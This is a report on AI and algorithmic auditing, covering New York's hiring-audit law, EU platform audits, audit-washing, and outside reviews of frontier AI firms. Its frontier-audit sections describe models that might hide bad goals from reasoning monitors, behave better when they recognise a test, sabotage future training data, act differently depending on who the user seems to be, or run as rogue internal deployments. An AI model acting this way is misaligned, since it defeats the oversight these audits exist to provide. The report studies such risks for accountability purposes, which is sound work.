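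Connecticut and Illinois have taken different approaches from New York. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from Local Law 144 but requires notices without audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Courts there may consider an employer's bias tests when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers an incentive to test that is missing from New York's law, but only if they expect to be sued. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which New York's law does not do, but Illinois does not require audits that could reveal violations.

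### Yearly audits of online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission named the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia.

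These audits are far broader than New York's. They cover how a platform handles reports of illegal content, explains its decisions to remove posts, labels advertisements and gives researchers access to data. The platform must also assess "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, children or public health, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Much of this concerns the algorithm that decides which videos people see. If a platform has signed an official code of conduct, the auditor also checks whether it follows the code.

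The platform chooses the auditor, but the act restricts the choice. The auditor cannot have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology.

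An audit then goes through these steps:

1. The platform gives the auditor the information it needs, including the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. The auditor examines the evidence. The platform must open its data and premises, answer questions and not try to influence the outcome.
3. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it could not examine something, it has to explain why.
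4. The auditor gives an overall opinion and recommends remedies for anything that was not fully positive.
5. Within a month, the platform adopts a written response. It must carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead.
6. The platform sends the audit report and its response to the authorities, and publishes both within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

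A negative conclusion on any one legal duty makes the overall opinion on the platform's compliance negative. Suppose an audit covers 50 duties and the platform has a 98% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, the platform has a 64% chance of a negative opinion. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms, and readers need to look at which duties each platform failed and how seriously.

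### Auditors and benchmarks in the first round

The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist firm that also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann had warned earlier that year that traditional auditors could turn an ambitious legal duty into a standardised routine. They feared that researchers' methods for studying algorithms would get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. The concern is reasonable, because financial auditors usually check whether a company has controls and follows them. That works well for checking whether a platform sends a statement of reasons when it removes a post, but much less well for finding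 out whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers, which requires experiments on the algorithm and evidence about its users.

A related problem is that the act often uses words such as "timely" and "effective" without a number, and the platform proposes the benchmarks for measuring them. Suppose a platform decides that answering a report of illegal content within seven days is timely, and it answers 98% of reports in that time. An auditor can confirm the 98%, but that doesn't settle the more important question of whether seven days is acceptable. Auditors may criticise a benchmark and still give a "positive with comments" verdict, so the comments can matter more to a reader than the verdict.

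The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It opened formal cases under the act against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta before any of the first audit reports were public. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. It had set out all three complaints in July 2024. The audits did not start the case, though they may have supplied evidence later.

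This is not necessarily a failure, because the Commission has its own investigators and can demand documents, so it doesn't need an auditor to find the most visible violations. Audits could be more useful for duties that nobody outside the company can observe, and for checking whether a platform has kept the promises in last year's response.

### Discretion, access and consequence

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
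| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that a company is covered | In practice, the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| What the auditor can see | What the employer and vendor agree to provide | All relevant data and premises, by law |
| Criterion | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, often measured against the platform's own benchmarks |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The report and the platform's response, without confidential parts |
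| After a bad result | No duty to act | A written response within a month, and possible fines for breaking the act |

The EU handles null compliance better because the Commission designates the platforms that must be audited, so outsiders don't have to guess whether a missing report means that a company is exempt. A company can dispute its designation, but it has to do so openly. The online fashion shop Zalando argued that the Commission had overcounted its users, and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025.

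New York's audit results are easier to check than the EU's. The impact ratio is a number with a public formula, which let Gerchick and colleagues work out its possible errors. No such calculation is possible for a finding that a platform's safeguards were "effective". However, New York attaches no consequence to the ratio, while the EU attaches large consequences to criteria that are much harder to define precisely.

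New York could not adopt the EU's approach unchanged, because it would have to supervise thousands of employers rather than a few dozen platforms. Placing the audit duty on vendors would require far fewer audits, since the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found involved just 22 vendors. Vendors also hold the data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national law would probably have to create this duty. Employers would still need to check their own results, since the same tool can pass at one company and fail at another.

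## Reports from auditors and from audits of frontier AI companies

Auditors working under New York's hiring law had trouble getting data and disagreed about what an audit was. Auditors of other AI systems report similar problems. Reviewers of frontier AI companies have also begun to publish detailed accounts of what they asked for, what they received and what the company changed as a result.

### What auditors say about their work

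Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first comprehensive survey of AI auditing. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work related to AI audits, sent a questionnaire to contacts at all the organisations, and interviewed ten leading figures. They received 152 replies, but only 56 came from people who had taken part in an AI audit. Most of the others were researchers or campaigners.

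For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, including large technology companies, government agencies and newsrooms. They also catalogued 390 tools for auditors, ranging from software to checklists.

Getting access to data was one of the obstacles interviewees mentioned most. One auditor from a campaign group said those given access are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. Companies that offer access often ask auditors to explain their plans first, which gives them time to prepare. Many outsiders therefore collect data themselves, with software that breaks whenever a website changes. One journalist preferred this approach and called inside access a possible "trap" because visitors see so little of the company.

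Auditors also lacked usable standards. Ojewale and colleagues found 184 tools for setting or managing standards, but 75 were statements of principle or similar documents. Some interviewees found such tools too vague, and others complained that they covered only fairness. In the 2022 survey, 62% of respondents had used existing software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7% had followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

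Very few of the 390 tools help once an audit has produced a result. Thirteen help people campaign for changes, and two help auditors present their findings. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that companies rarely publish their internal audits, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody acted on the recommendations. The researchers want the law to require disclosure of the main findings.

These respondents can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Both teams started with people they already knew or could find, and people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. If the 7% refers to the 56 people who had done an audit, it is four people. Even if those 56 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with about 2% to 17% of all auditors. Auditors also gain from the survey's first recommendation, laws that require audits. Their complaints about standards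 are more convincing, because they came both from people inside large companies and from the campaigners who investigate those companies.

### Audit-washing

Without an agreed definition of an audit, a company can commission a lax one and present it as rigorous. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They point out that the word "audit" is used so loosely that a company that has only assessed itself can let people assume independent experts investigated it.

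A weak audit is worse than no audit, because it draws attention away from a faulty system and gives people an excuse to keep using it. Goodman and Trehu add that even a competent audit can do harm. It may lend respectability to a tool that should not exist, such as one based on a pseudoscientific theory of what makes a good employee. Companies may also see no need to do more than the audit measures.

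Their examples include HireVue, a video-interview company whose tools appear in several of the New York audits. HireVue advertised its product as having passed a civil rights audit. It had hired a consulting firm, ORCAA, whose work included reading company documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Critics questioned the auditor's independence and the audit's scope, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, so readers who disagreed with the advertising could not freely explain why.

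Its competitor pymetrics was more open and published the full method and results of an audit in which academics examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. It advertised this as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Even a thorough audit covers only what the auditor was asked to examine. Examining the code would not necessarily reveal the adverse impacts that Bommasani and colleagues later found when they tested pymetrics's results position by position.

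Audits required by a legal order can also be audit-washing. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who measures the company against goals the company set itself. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the period it covered, courts ruled against Google in several cases, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

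Goodman and Trehu also discuss the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nobody could force it to do so. The report embarrassed Facebook in public, so it is a better example of an honest audit without consequences than of audit-washing.

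### Can standards and supervision prevent it?

Financial auditing started in a similar state. When English law first required company audits in the mid-19th century, auditors had no professional body, uniform standards or set training. Accountants in the United States began to organise around 1900, and federal laws of 1933 and 1934 required public companies to have their accounts audited. Today a recognised body sets accounting standards, a separate one inspects auditors, and an auditor who misses a false statement can be liable to investors.

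Goodman and Trehu conclude that AI audits can be worthwhile if the rules specify who audits, what they examine, why, and by what standard. Raji and colleagues likewise treat the many compromised auditors in other industries as a reason to design a better system rather than abandon outside audits.

This is a good answer to the HireVue case. A standard public report would have stated the audit's scope, and a supervisor could have punished a misleading summary. An external standard would also have stopped Google from being measured only against its own goals. But supervision only reduces the problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed long after the reforms that followed Enron. Finance also took most of a century to move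 from the first compulsory audits to the laws of the 1930s, and most of its reforms followed a crash or a scandal.

### Frontier audits in December 2025 and a year later

Brundage and colleagues assessed outside reviews of frontier AI, as of December 2025, on seven dimensions. Some companies have since let reviewers see more. METR, a US non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, has done much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part. The study assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without its permission or control.

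| | December 2025 | Changes by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Few details; some companies did not name their outside evaluators | More full reviews, some with a statement about redactions |
| Access | Mostly the ability to send queries | Unredacted risk reports from Anthropic; four companies in METR's pilot |
| Rigour | Days or weeks of testing, with far fewer resources than the developer | Still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit |
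| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, negotiated one by one | An audit law in Illinois, with the first audits due in 2028 |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off tests, which later updates could make obsolete | A proposal from Anthropic to host outside evaluators permanently |
| Scope | Mostly the model itself | Agents and automated research inside the company |
| Scale and independence | A few volunteers, on whose goodwill the evaluators depended | More volunteers, and a pledge by six companies to hire auditors |

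Even basic access was unreliable in 2025. Evaluators faced very low query limits, and developers sometimes, without notice, updated a model during the tests or switched to a weaker one when their computers were busy.

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Google, Meta and the other signatories of the White House pledge will therefore have very few auditors to choose from.

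In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors more of its training and testing than it did at the time of the review.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit "sabotage", meaning harmful actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They describe the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. METR then reviewed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

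**The request.** On 20 August, Anthropic gave METR a draft and asked two questions. Was the argument sound, and were the planned redactions reasonable?

METR read the unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company knew of no hidden abilities METR had not heard about. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to interview only one person before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies.

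One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

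**The disputes.** METR's earlier draft listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version has 12, three of them significant:

- Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without ever writing them down, so monitoring its reasoning would not necessarily reveal them.
- The model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken the tests that Anthropic relied on most.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models.

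METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do serious damage.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's review before publication. Anthropic made no changes and linked to the review from its own report. METR found the redactions justified, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions.

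The correction is the best evidence here that an outside reviewer can improve what a company tells the public. It also shows how much the review depended on Anthropic. METR asked the right question, but Anthropic had to search its own records and report an inconvenient answer. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power that had gone into the models. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and one staff interview would probably not have revealed that the answer was wrong.

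Anthropic continued the practice with a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research. Both times, METR reviewed a revised text as well and promised a further update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. This promise guards against a company editing a report after the reviewer has endorsed it.

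### The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards after release, so it wanted to know beforehand whether a criminal could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. It decided to attempt the retraining itself, and first tested its method on an older model, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method.

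OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. METR (2025) reports that a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model. The reviewers saw an early draft of a research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on the retrained o4-mini, and they had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

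The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, built a new test on the same subject from unpublished material, and reported the model's refusals separately from its failures to answer correctly. It rejected a proposal to use a stronger testing setup in every evaluation because it expected little extra gain. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below its "High" danger level.

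METR made 17 of the recommendations and counted eight as implemented, including five of its six most urgent. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI to state clearly which results would put a model in the "High" category. This mattered because an earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and only the fourth, on laboratory procedures, still kept it out of that category. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

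METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage comparing the early draft of the research paper with the published version, because it considered drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote. The passage concerned the danger thresholds, the one urgent matter still in dispute. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but readers can't judge whether the missing passage was important.

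The review clearly improved OpenAI's tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was safe to release, because the reviewers never learned what result would have stopped it.

### Who controls publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything about their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the work the assessor produces, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its reasons for refusing approval. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

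Anthropic has offered future evaluators broader terms. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of more capable models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

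Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will become their friends. This worry is well founded, since inspectors of factory suppliers were more lenient with those they had visited before. Chiodo also thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game". That goes too far, because nobody should publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, and METR's reviews show that an auditor who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

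Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. METR's experience partly supports this. METR uncovered the mistake about Anthropic's training by asking questions, but establishing the facts took a written answer and a search of the records.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also see a better-behaved model than its customers do. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. With employees of AI companies, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Auditors could run the same tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

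### Private auditors or government institutes?

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for private assessors, want private organisations to do most frontier audits and governments to supervise them. Their main argument is that governments struggle to maintain the necessary expertise, because it is hard for them to match AI companies' salaries and keep up with new models. A regulator that does not understand a product ends up relying on its maker, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed how dangerous it can be to let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

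The staffing figures do not fully fit this argument, since a government that is willing to pay can evidently build a capable team. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20. The British institute also had far more resources than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government bodies have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

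Neither kind of auditor is fully independent. Private evaluators need the developer's goodwill to see its next model, and some take its money. A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, but ministers may want a national AI company to succeed, or may put pressure on one they dislike. Brundage and colleagues add that leaving audits to private organisations avoids giving the government too much control over AI. Secrecy is a problem with both. Government institutes publish little about their assessments, although the British one publishes more than most.

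Governments' clearest advantage over private auditors is legal power. A private auditor can only ask a company for a document, while a legislature can require the company to produce it and a regulator can impose a fine. The institutes did not have this power over the companies they tested in 2025, when access was still voluntary. The EU's AI Office does, and it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for refusing to answer its questions.

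Private teams could do the regular audits, and a government institute could check their work by repeating a random sample, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The institute would need its own right of access, because otherwise a company could refuse the repeat audit.

### Companies that refuse

None of these reports shows how a company that refuses access would fare in a review. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their reviewers, chose the subject and could prepare. Suppose six of ten companies have good safeguards. Five of those six let reviewers in, but only one of the other four does. Reviewers would find good safeguards at five of the six companies they visited, or 83%, though only 60% of all ten companies have them.

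Companies' control over publication could further bias the set of published reviews. If a company blocked a critical review, a contract like OpenAI's might prevent the reviewer from mentioning it, so outsiders cannot count such cases.

A company with good safeguards may still refuse access because it worries about leaks or lacks the staff to supervise visitors. Chinese and American laws also restrict sharing sensitive data and technology between the two countries. In late 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release, and found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked less consistently with outside assessors than Anthropic and OpenAI had. Meta took part in the 2026 pilot, which shows that a company's attitude can change.

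For now, outsiders can judge companies that refuse audits only by their public products and published safety policies, which groups such as SaferAI grade. From 2028, the Illinois audits will also cover large developers that would not have volunteered.
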